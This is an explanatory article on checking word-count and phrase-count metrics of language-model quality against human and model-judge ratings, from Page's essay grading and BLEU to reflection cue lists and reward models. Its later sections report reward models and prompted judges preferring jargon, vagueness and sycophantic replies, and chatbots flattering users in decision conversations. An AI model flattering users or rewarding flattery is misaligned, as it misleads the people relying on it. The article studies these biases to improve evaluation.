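# Checking word-count and phrase-count metrics of language-model quality against human judgement

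## What surface proxies are and why they need checking

People often evaluate language models (the programs behind chatbots) by counting things in the text, such as how many words a reply has, how often it uses "wait", or how often it repeats a stock phrase. These counts are proxies for qualities that nobody can count, such as sound reasoning or honest uncertainty, and the only way to find out whether they are good proxies is to compare them with readers' judgement. Researchers faced the same problem with school essays in the 1960s and with machine translation around 2000.

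Suppose a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%, and someone asks two models for the final price. One writes: "The rise adds $20, which makes $100. Let me double-check: a quarter of 80 is 20, so that holds. The cut then takes the same 25% back off. Wait, let me double-check that. Up 25%, down 25%, so the two cancel. The price is $80." The other writes: "80 × 1.25 = 100, and 100 × 0.75 = 75. The price is $75." The second, shorter answer is right. But a metric that treats "wait" and "let me double-check" as signs of careful reasoning would give the wrong answer three hits in 45 words, about 67 per 1,000, and the right answer none.

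The wrong answer contains words for checking, but only one of its two checks is real. In that one, the model works out a quarter of 80 again, while in the other it only repeats the claim under test. The result is false, yet a reader grading the reasoning might give some credit for the sound first step. The count measures the words, and whether it also tracks real checking, correctness or the reader's grade is a separate question for each.

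### The vocabulary

A *surface feature* is a property of text that a program can count without understanding the text, such as its length or its uses of a particular word or phrase. A *construct* is the quality someone wants to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the term from social science, where it means a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. *Reference labels* are the ratings used to check the metric. They come from human readers or from a *model judge*, a language model prompted to rate or label another model's output.

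*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same text agree. *Validity* is how well a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure, rather than something else. A word count is about as reliable as a measurement can be, since it gives three every time for the wrong answer about the shop, but this doesn't show whether it is a valid measure of quality.

A few terms from machine learning also recur. A *token* is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or a piece of one. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower set of examples. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward, in which a scoring rule rates the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. (A word count can serve as that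 scoring rule.)

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured. Even a suggestion by the makers that their design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence.

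### Project Essay Grade

In December 1964, Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade (PEG), an attempt to grade school essays by computer. No program at the time could measure how well a student had chosen words, so Page looked for features a program could count that correlated with what teachers valued.

*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) introduced the terms *trin* and *prox*. A trin is an intrinsic quality that matters to the human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is whatever the computer measures to approximate a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which a program can find by looking up every word in a list of common ones. Later writers call a trin a construct, and Page's proxes were surface features used as proxy metrics.

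The procedure was simple enough to describe in full. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by high-school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted thirty features in each. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that brought a sum of the features as close as possible to the teachers' ratings. Miller, in *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, gives the equation that scores a new essay:

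$$\text{score} = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the value of the $i$-th prox, $\beta_i$ its weight and $\alpha$ a constant.

Page printed all thirty proxes with their correlations (a correlation runs from −1 to 1 and tells how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together). Some of them:

| Feature | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
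| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 | .32 |
| Prepositions | .25 | .10 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | −.12 | .06 |

Together the thirty features had a multiple correlation of .71 with the teachers' ratings, and so accounted for about half of the variation. Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others. He put the computer's marks beside those of four human judges in a table titled "Which one is the computer?" The correlations between pairs of judges ran from .44 to .61 and did not reveal which judge was the computer. This was a success, but matching the teachers was a weak test because they did not agree closely with one another. As Miller points out, a correlation of .50 between judges is rarely good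 enough for an important test.

The project also tested lists of phrases that looked sensible beforehand, with mixed results. One of Page's colleagues, Donald Marcotte, built a phrase analyser and found that clichés, as people usually list them, had little to do with how teachers judged the essays. Another, Jack Hiller, listed words and phrases for opinionation and vagueness and correctly predicted that they would be associated with poor writing. People now run similar lists of stock phrases and hedges over chatbot replies.

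### Predicting a mark and measuring what earned it

Page was candid about what the program did. It simulated the teachers' judgement, in Page's words, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". By Page's own account the programs largely ignored the order of words. Scramble the words inside every sentence of a good essay and most of the thirty counts stay where they were, so the mark would hardly move, while no teacher could read the result. (Critics later got high marks from scoring software with deliberate nonsense.)

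In 1966 Page had 256 essays rated on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay, and used the same thirty features, with new weights, to predict each trait. The multiple correlation was .69 for mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like), .72 for ideas and .71 for creativity, though none of the thirty features has anything to do with ideas. Probably students with better ideas also wrote longer essays with a wider range of words, or the teachers' overall impression of an essay influenced all five ratings. Either would produce the correlation without the program measuring ideas.

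A plausible argument for using a feature can also be wrong. Miller quotes an earlier paper in which Page proposed prepositions or subordinating conjunctions ("because", "although") as a stand-in for the complexity of a student's sentences, which sounds like a virtue in an essay. In the table above, prepositions go with higher ratings, but subordinating conjunctions go weakly with lower ones. Subordinating conjunctions may still track complexity well enough, since the teachers rated overall quality, not complexity, but anyone who had counted them as a sign of good writing would have had the relationship backwards.

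Another problem is that human raters tend to give longer essays higher marks, as Education Week (1995) noted in a report on a later version of Page's software. A program that learns its weights from those marks learns the same tendency. If the raters are partly rewarding length itself, the program will agree with them more closely by rewarding it too, and so will score better in a check against their marks.

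Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, argued that how a machine gets its scores matters even when they match human scores. By then the match was often excellent. In one study they list, on essays from a teacher-licensing test, PEG correlated at .74 on average with each human rater, while the raters correlated at .65 with one another. Ben-Simon and Bennett considered such agreement desirable and perhaps necessary, but not sufficient. They had two committees of writing experts set the weights for e-rater, a commercial scoring program, according to what the experts believed good writing required. The committees began with very similar weights. One then saw the weights that best predicted human marks, and its revised version behaved much like the statistical one. The other committee never saw those weights, and its version differed consistently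 from the statistical scoring. So the weights that best reproduce raters' marks need not be the ones that writing experts would defend.

Language models still have this problem. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On the Cambridge assignments, the best model ranked students about as well as human markers do. Its rank correlation was .67, and published figures for pairs of human markers run from .47 to .93. Agreement was clearly worse at the other two universities. Even when two markers give the same mark, Corsi and colleagues point out, they may be weighing entirely different evidence. They also extracted 33 features from each assignment, including word count and measures of vocabulary and readability, and found that the models' marks followed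 the linguistic features more strongly than the human marks did.

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side, however. It tests a scorer for short answers about workplace and study situations. A model judge first looks for specified behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression turns its findings into a score from 1 to 5. Repeating each answer in full, which doubles the length and adds nothing, lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. The same change had raised scores from an earlier program, also a neural network, by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the scores unchanged. Adding a stock sentence about approaching the situation in a respectful and non-judgmental manner raised the average slightly, to 3.28. A scorer can evidently resist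 padding if its makers design it around the construct it is meant to measure, though a well-chosen phrase may still raise the score slightly.

### BLEU and the habit of validating by correlation

Page checked the program against teachers because teachers' marks were what it was meant to predict. Machine translation was the turning point in making the same check a general rule for judging metrics in language technology. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in *BLEU* to score a translation by counting the runs of one to four words that it shares with professional translations of the same text, with a penalty for translations that are too short. They compared the scores of three translation programs and two human translators with ratings from two groups of ten people. The scores had a correlation of .99 with the ratings of native English speakers and .96 with those of native Chinese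 speakers. A companion paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002), stated the principle that "the higher its correlation with human judgment, the better the metric is".

Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. They rest on five data points, and the two humans scored far above the three programs (.19 and .26 on the BLEU scale, against .05 to .09), so much of the correlation comes from that one gap. BLEU did also put the two closest programs in the order the judges chose. Papineni and colleagues were clear that the score only had to match human judgement on average over a whole set of texts. They expected accidents to cancel out when comparing whole systems, such as a fluent "East Asian economy" losing points because every professional happened to write "economy of East Asia". They had shown *system-level agreement*, which is agreement with raters on the ranking of whole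 systems. Anyone who uses a count to judge a single reply needs *item-level agreement*, which is agreement on individual texts and is a different and usually harder test.

Later results have been uneven. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed two decades of such comparisons and found that metrics are introduced with good correlations on one task but often don't correlate well on another. One group found that the single-word version of ROUGE, an overlap score for summaries, was the weakest variant on news summaries, while another group, using different data, found it the best. BLEU is still in use. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), its agreement with human judgements was close to chance for translations from Spanish into Esperanto, and it correlated moderately with them in the other direction. Metrics built on trained neural networks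 did better in both directions.

### Why people count anyway

The first reason to use counts is that they save time and money. Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluations of translation could take months, while developers needed to know every day whether a change had helped, and their metric, BLEU, took only seconds. Model judges have closed some of the gap between human evaluation and automatic metrics. Oliva and colleagues report that these judges often correlate with human ratings better than the older metrics do, but they are much slower and more expensive than a word count.

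A count is also repeatable. PEG gave the same essay the same mark every time, whereas Miller cites a correlation of only .81 between a human marker's first and second marking of the same essays. Model judges can be inconsistent too. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model gave identical essays different scores on repeated runs.

Surface proxies are also transparent, as long as the list of what they count is public. Anyone can read a list of twenty phrases and argue with it, which they can't do with the inside of a neural network. But Ben-Simon and Bennett observed that by 2007 the owners of PEG no longer disclosed which features went into its scores.

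Lastly, counting words from a fixed list avoids the biases that model judges seem to have when scoring. Oliva and colleagues list biases towards wordy answers, certain lengths and kinds of text familiar to the model. But the count still depends on which words somebody chose for the list. In the shop example, removing "let me double-check" from the list reduces the wrong answer's count from three hits to one, even though the answer is unchanged.

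## How a word or phrase count becomes a score

After choosing which words or phrases to count, an evaluator must decide which text to search, what qualifies as a hit, what to divide the hits by and how to turn many replies into one figure. Each of these decisions can change the result, and some can reverse it.

### The cue list

A *cue list* is the fixed set of words and phrases that a counting metric looks for. Researchers have published many for "self-reflection", which is when a reasoning model goes back over its own work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used ten words, which three experts chose by merging their separate lists. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 15 narrower items, such as "recheck" and "go over the steps", none of which is on the DeepSeek list. It left out "wait" and "try again"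 because they often produced false hits.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), *SRPO* (2025), *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) each used its own list.

| List | Items | "wait" | "rethink" | Other everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 10 | yes | no | but, however, check, error, wrong |
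| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 15 | no | yes | none |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 7 | yes | yes | however, alternatively |
| *SRPO* | 14 | yes | yes | but, maybe |
| *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* | 15 | yes | yes | however, check, examine, analyze |
| Zhu and colleagues | 17 | yes | yes | none |

No item is on all six lists. If a list includes "but" and "however", any argument that contains a contrast will be counted as reflection, while a narrow list misses reflection that the model phrases in other words.

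A score based on a long list can also depend almost entirely on one item. Zhu and colleagues counted their 17 items in the output of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. About 97.2% of the hits were "wait", a word that Liu, Chen and colleagues had excluded. If the model had used each of the other 16 items twice as often, the total would have risen by less than 3%.

Borrowing a list is risky too, because models use different words. *Through the Valley* (2025) reuses the list from Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose own counts show "re-evaluate" among the most common cues in one family of models and absent from another. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, describe a model that wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. That model hardly reflects if measured by its use of "wait", but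 the DeepSeek-R1 list, which includes "but", would rank it far above most others.

### The text to search

A reasoning model produces a trace and then an answer, and the program has to search either or both. Kou and colleagues read the seven matches for "wait" that they found in 1.5 million tokens from a Mistral model after reinforcement learning. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the model had given its final answer, so a search that stopped at that answer would have missed them. The remaining matches were in garbled text.

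If a user writes "Wait, are you sure?" and the model quotes the line before replying, the program counts the user's "wait" as the model's unless it strips out quotations first. The same error occurs when the model repeats text from pasted documents, code, or the user's question, which models often restate.

### Matching

The simplest search looks for a string of letters anywhere in the text, so it finds "correct" inside "incorrect" and "but" inside "attribute". The usual fix is to require a word boundary, meaning that a match can't have a letter directly before or after it. "Check" then still matches in "double-check", because a hyphen isn't a letter, but not in "recheck". Overlapping items can also count one phrase twice, so "Let me check again" produces two matches if the list includes both "check" and "check again".

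Capitals and punctuation can greatly change a word count. *Pensez* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model for French, lists "wait," (2,504 uses), "wait" (37) and "wait." (14) on separate rows for a DeepSeek model. A program that splits text at spaces and counts only "wait" without punctuation would find 37 of the 2,555 uses.

Kou and colleagues instead match every spelling in ordinary text and ignore capitals. They avoid matching tokens because different models' software splits "Wait," and "wait" into different pieces. In their results, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens over the reinforcement learning of OLMo-3, an open model, but the share written as "Wait,", with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Counting only that form would have shown a rise from about 4.4 to about 4.7 uses per 1,000 tokens, missing nearly all of the increase.

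Spelling rules cannot distinguish between a word's different meanings. "Wait" is an ordinary verb in a problem about queues, "error" is part of "margin of error", and "there is no need to double-check" contains a phrase for checking but means that no check will follow. Liu, Chen and colleagues quote a reply that includes "increase k and check again". "Check again" is on their list, but here it describes the next step in trying out values of *k* rather than doubt about earlier work.

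A keyword count can also fail in the opposite way, by missing behaviour that no listed keyword marks. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tracked a mathematics model through training with a count of seven keywords and with GPT-4o as a judge. The keywords stayed rare throughout, while GPT-4o found more and more checking, backtracking and similar behaviour. In one reply the model tests its results with "Let's check", which is not on the list. The paper may somewhat overstate the contrast. One example that it presents as free of keywords contains "Let's try again", which is on the list, and another is counted as verification although the solution works out each quantity only once.

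### Normalising

Suppose reply A has 20 words and 2 hedges (words such as "perhaps" that soften a claim), and reply B has 200 words and 10 hedges. The *word rate* divides the hits by the length of the text:

$$\text{word rate} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{words}}$$

| Measure | Reply A | Reply B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 | 10 | B |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 100 | 50 | A |
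| Any hedge at all? | yes | yes | tie |

All three measures are valid. The raw count is the number of hedges a reader meets, the rate is how densely they occur, and the yes/no indicator only separates replies that hedge from replies that don't. But a single hedge changes the rate more in a short text than in a long one. Removing one hedge from A halves its rate to 50, the same as B's, while removing one from B lowers its rate only to 45.

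Many published comparisons use raw counts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training, but Kou and colleagues point out that these counts are not normalised. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that replies also got longer. The average correct reply was 621 characters for the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and 4,965 characters, about eight times as long, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. The number of reflective words per 1,000 words may therefore not have risen, though these figures can't confirm that because they come from different sets of replies.

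The same doubt applies to smaller differences. As evidence of better self-correction, *Reflective Recovery* (2026) reports that its model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for a baseline. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how long the replies were. In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) report that their training method produced more reflection keywords but also replies 13% to 30% longer than the baselines'. They treat the keywords as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning and do not mention correcting for length.

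### From many replies to one figure

Averaging the replies' rates and pooling their counts give different results. The average of A's rate and B's is 75 hedges per 1,000 words. Pooling the two replies gives 12 hedges in 220 words, or about 55 per 1,000. The pooled rate is closer to the longer reply's rate because pooling weights each reply by its length, while averaging counts a 20-word reply as much as a 200-word one.

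Yes/no indicators avoid that choice and work well when the difference is large. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, found reflective expressions such as "wait" and "verify" in 309 of 500 replies before fine-tuning and in 5 of 500 afterwards, a difference too large for any plausible change to the list to erase. But an indicator gives the same mark to a reply with one "wait" and a reply with forty, so it can't show further increases once nearly every reply contains a listed item. Zhu and colleagues mark a reply as reflective if it contains any of their 17 items, and by that rule their fine-tuned model reflects almost 100% of the time.

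The score also depends on the unit being labelled. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who combine keywords with a model judge, mark a question as showing reflection if any of its eight replies does. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of showing reflection, 57% of questions would be marked as reflective, since $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. *ReflCtrl* (2025) labels single steps instead, splitting each trace at blank lines and looking for phrases such as "Let me check". A share of reflective steps computed this way depends partly on how often the model leaves a blank line.

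### Temperature, length limits and cut-off replies

A rate can also change with the sampling temperature, even if the model stays the same. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature* adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Suppose "Wait" has a 50% chance of opening the next sentence at a temperature of 1, and two other openings have 25% each. At a temperature of 0.6, the chance of "Wait" rises to about 61%.

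The effect can be far larger over a whole reply. Kou and colleagues sampled the final OLMo-3 model at a temperature of 1.0 and got 12.4 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6 it produced 76.5, and 29.1% of its replies reached the length limit. Loops may account for much of the increase. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed that some reflections repeat, each repetition making the next more likely, until the model is stuck. They removed such endings before counting because the loops could skew the statistics.

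If a reply gets stuck in a loop, the length limit determines how many repetitions the program counts. The limit may also cut off the part that matters in an ordinary reply. For example, a 4,000-token reply might use "wait" twice in the first 3,000 tokens and eight times in the last 1,000, where the model checks its answer. The full reply has a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 tokens, but a 3,000-token limit lowers it to 0.67. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 32,784 tokens for this reason. Leaving out unfinished replies also avoids the problem, but the remaining replies then come disproportionately from easy questions, because hard questions tend to produce the longest replies.

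The questions and the prompt also affect the rate. Among finished replies, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on school arithmetic problems and 0.22 times on a set of science questions whose standard prompt begins with worked examples. Kou and colleagues therefore compare rates only between versions of a model run under the same settings. Some of these comparisons give similar results under different ways of counting and sampling. After 400 steps of training, OLMo-3 used "wait" 1.58 times as often as its base model per token and 1.43 times as often per sentence. When the software always took the most likely token instead of drawing at random, the per-token figure was 1.55.

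### Mixtures and similarity scores

The metrics so far count each hit as one point. A weighted mixture gives each cue its own weight and adds up the results, as Page's formula did with its thirty features. Other mixtures divide one count by another. SELFDOUBT, an uncertainty score that Kou and colleagues describe, is $h/(v+1)$, where $h$ is the number of hedges and $v$ the number of phrases for verifying. Its published word lists do not contain "wait". The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also keeps the ratio from cancelling out length. A reply with four hedges and one verifying phrase scores 2, while a reply twice as long in the same style, with eight hedges and two verifying phrases, scores 2.67.

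Overlap scores such as BLEU have no cue list, because they count the words a reply shares with a reference text. Embedding similarity replaces shared words with a comparison of meaning: a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Comparing a reply with a reference text by meaning can match "I'm not certain" with "I can't be sure", which a count would miss unless both phrases were on its list. But open-ended conversations rarely have a reference text, and the score measures how closely the reply resembles that text, not how often it hedges.

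## Human ratings and model judges as the standard of comparison

Checking whether a count of hedges tracks honest uncertainty requires labelling a sample of replies for honest uncertainty and comparing the labels with the counts. The result depends as much on the labels as on the counts. Human raters disagree with one another, and some of the surface features that the metrics count also influence their labels. These features sometimes influence model judges more strongly.

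### Collecting ratings from people

A rater can score each reply on a scale, for example from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two replies. Scores can show that all the replies are bad, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Choosing between two replies avoids that problem, though it doesn't show how much better the chosen one is. It can also take more work, since ten replies need ten ratings but form 45 pairs. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) combined the two formats. Its crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw two replies at a time but scored each one separately, because earlier research had found that raters agree most that way.

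In the same study, one group of raters scored 900 texts for overall quality without a rubric, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered a rubric of ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it refused a reasonable request or contained a factual error. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A general quality rating is therefore a poor reference label for a metric meant to track accuracy.

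Asking raters specific questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues planted replies that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers scored the planted reply lower than its neighbour more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the planted replies, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less true. They had probably decided the reply was bad and let that influence their other answers. Page's essay raters may have done the same when they scored separate traits.

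*Blinding* means hiding from raters anything other than the text that might sway them, such as the model's name or the metric's score. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate research hypotheses and told them that AI had generated them. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, regardless of how novel, feasible or likely to be true they judged them to be. Because all the raters knew the source, the study can't separate a reaction to the ideas from a reaction to AI. Blinding also can't hide surface features of the text, such as the word "wait", because raters have to read the text to rate it.

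Ideally, at least two people label each text without seeing each other's labels. If they disagree, a third person can decide or the two can discuss the case, a step known as *adjudication*. Other ways of settling disagreements take less work. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took the majority of three votes, and Hosking and colleagues averaged four scores. Each of these methods produces a single label that doesn't show how much people disagreed, so researchers need to measure agreement on the original labels.

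Hosking and colleagues collected five sets of labels for each of 200 pairs of texts. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from .94 on whether a reply was a refusal to .64 on whether it contained a factual error. Checking a fact takes more effort than recognizing a refusal, and sometimes requires knowledge. Experts can check more than lay raters, but they cost more, and the reluctance of Bao's senior scientists suggests that experts have leanings of their own.

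### How disagreement limits a metric

Suppose each rating is the sum of a judgement that all raters share and an error that belongs to one rater, and that the errors are independent of one another and of the shared judgement. If the shared part accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in the ratings, two raters' scores will have a correlation of $\rho$. Now take a perfect metric, which reproduces the shared judgement exactly. If one rater's scores have a variance of 1, the metric has a variance of $\rho$, and its covariance with the rater is also $\rho$. Its correlation with that rater is then

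$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{1}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If raters correlate at .25 with one another, even a perfect metric will correlate at only .50 with any one of them. Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their errors, so the limit rises to about .76 for the average of four such raters.

This explains how PEG's scores for the teacher-licensing essays could agree with the raters' scores better than the raters agreed with one another, because PEG's scores did not contain a second rater's error. Their correlation with the raters' scores was .74, still below the limit of about .81 for those raters.

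Pairwise comparisons have a similar limit. Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in 61% of comparisons. If all reviewers side with the shared preference at the same rate, that rate is about 73%. A perfect metric would then appear wrong in more than a quarter of its comparisons with a single reviewer.

A phrase count may correlate weakly with human ratings because the count is a poor measure of quality or because the ratings are unreliable. Readers can't tell which without a measure of how well the raters agree.

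### Assertiveness, length and other surface features

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people believe a confident text more readily. The language models they used are long out of date, but the experiment was about the raters. They used hidden instructions to make some replies authoritative and persuasive and others cautious and uncertain. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,500 replies for quality, errors and assertiveness, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error.

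The crowdworkers underestimated how often replies contained factual errors, by more for assertive replies and by less for cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. But if those labels are roughly right, hedging led the crowdworkers to suspect errors that weren't there, so testing a hedge count against the crowdworkers' labels would make it look like a better sign of inaccuracy than it is.

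Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of .68, but this doesn't show which influenced the other, since good replies may sound more confident. The effect of length is also hard to separate from quality. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to the wordy, chatty style, but a long answer may also cover more of the question.

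Bharadwaj and colleagues separated such features from the content by rewriting replies. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user, often including flattery). For each feature, a language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, not the original, so that any marks of rewriting would appear in both. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

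With the content held roughly constant, people mostly did not favor these features. The average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −.12, a slight dislike, but people did like lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of ordinary replies from a collection of human preferences. When only one reply in a pair had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The replies also differed in other ways, so people may have chosen the ones with jargon for some other feature. A jargon count could therefore correlate with human preference in ordinary replies even though people prefer the version without jargon when the content is the same.

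### Reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from people's choices to score new replies, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It turns the scores of two replies, $s_1$ and $s_2$, into a probability that a person would prefer the first:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, the network predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73% for the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts the network so that the replies people chose get higher scores than the ones they rejected. If people chose replies with jargon slightly more often than not, the network can learn to give higher scores for jargon itself.

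Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on their rewritten pairs. All four had been trained on the collection that contained those 2,500 pairs. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority human vote on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half, which is worse than chance. The features had an average correlation of +.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −.12 with people's.

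The reward models did much better on lists, where they disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. On sycophancy, they chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, or slightly less, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Similar overall rates don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs, since two voters who each choose the flattering reply half the time can still differ on every pair.

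Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected some of this bias by retraining the reward models with extra examples in which the rejected reply had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. The tests used single questions in English and deliberately exaggerated rewrites, so the figures may differ for ordinary conversations.

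The study also included three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) prompted to choose between replies. The models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Anyone who checked a count of flattering phrases against the models' choices would probably conclude that flattery improves a reply.

### What a model judge receives and returns

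A prompted judge usually receives the text, the user's request and a rubric. Some judges also get a reference answer or examples of earlier ratings. The judge returns a label, a score or a choice between two texts, sometimes with written reasons. To validate it, researchers have it rate texts that people have already rated, then measure how well its ratings match theirs.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared the judgements of 11 language models with human ratings on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 rated items. They gave the models the human raters' instructions where these were available, and asked for a label without an explanation. If a model failed to return a valid label, they substituted a random one, which lowers the scores of models that often refuse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples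 and rewording the prompt brought no consistent improvement.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, the best judge on average. It shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, for categories and a rank correlation for graded ratings. The last column shows how well a single person matched the group's combined ratings, where Bavaresco and colleagues could estimate this.

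| Material | Statistic | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, natural) | kappa | .84 | – |
| Mathematical reasoning traces (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | correlation | .82 | – |
| Generated recipes | correlation | .78 | .65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | .72 | .74 |
| Conversations on set topics (Topical Chat) | correlation | .26 | .56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −.24 | .27 |

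GPT-4o agreed with the group's ratings of recipes better than one person typically did. On conversation safety, its agreement was worse than chance, though people hardly agreed with one another either. On Topical Chat, people agreed with one another fairly well but GPT-4o did not agree with them, so disagreement among people doesn't explain all the low scores. A model that judges recipes well may be of little use for rating conversation.

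The models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about text from other models, which is a problem for anyone using them to evaluate chatbots. On graded ratings, they all agreed more with lay raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters may rely more on surface features, which language models also pick up, but they call this speculative. If they are right, a judge could pass a check against crowdworkers partly because it relies on the same surface features.

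GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may well do better. Bavaresco and colleagues' advice to check a judge on the task at hand applies to any model.

### A judge checked on its own task

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate 10,019 conversations in which people discussed a decision, such as how to invest money, with a chatbot. Claude marked which arguments the chatbot had raised, using a list prepared for each decision, and rated from 1 to 9 how flattering the chatbot was and how much it agreed with the user. As a check, four research assistants answered the same questions about 160 of the conversations, with two assistants rating each one.

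| | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on whether the chatbot raised an argument | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Correlation of flattery ratings | .45 | .22 |
| Correlation of agreement ratings | .30 | .42 |

The agreement percentages for arguments look high partly because most arguments on the lists didn't come up. The assistants marked 31% of them as present, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Claude would agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it were right 93% of the time and a person 84%. That calculation assumes that Claude and the assistants make independent mistakes. If they tended to make the same mistakes, a less accurate judge could also reach 79% agreement.

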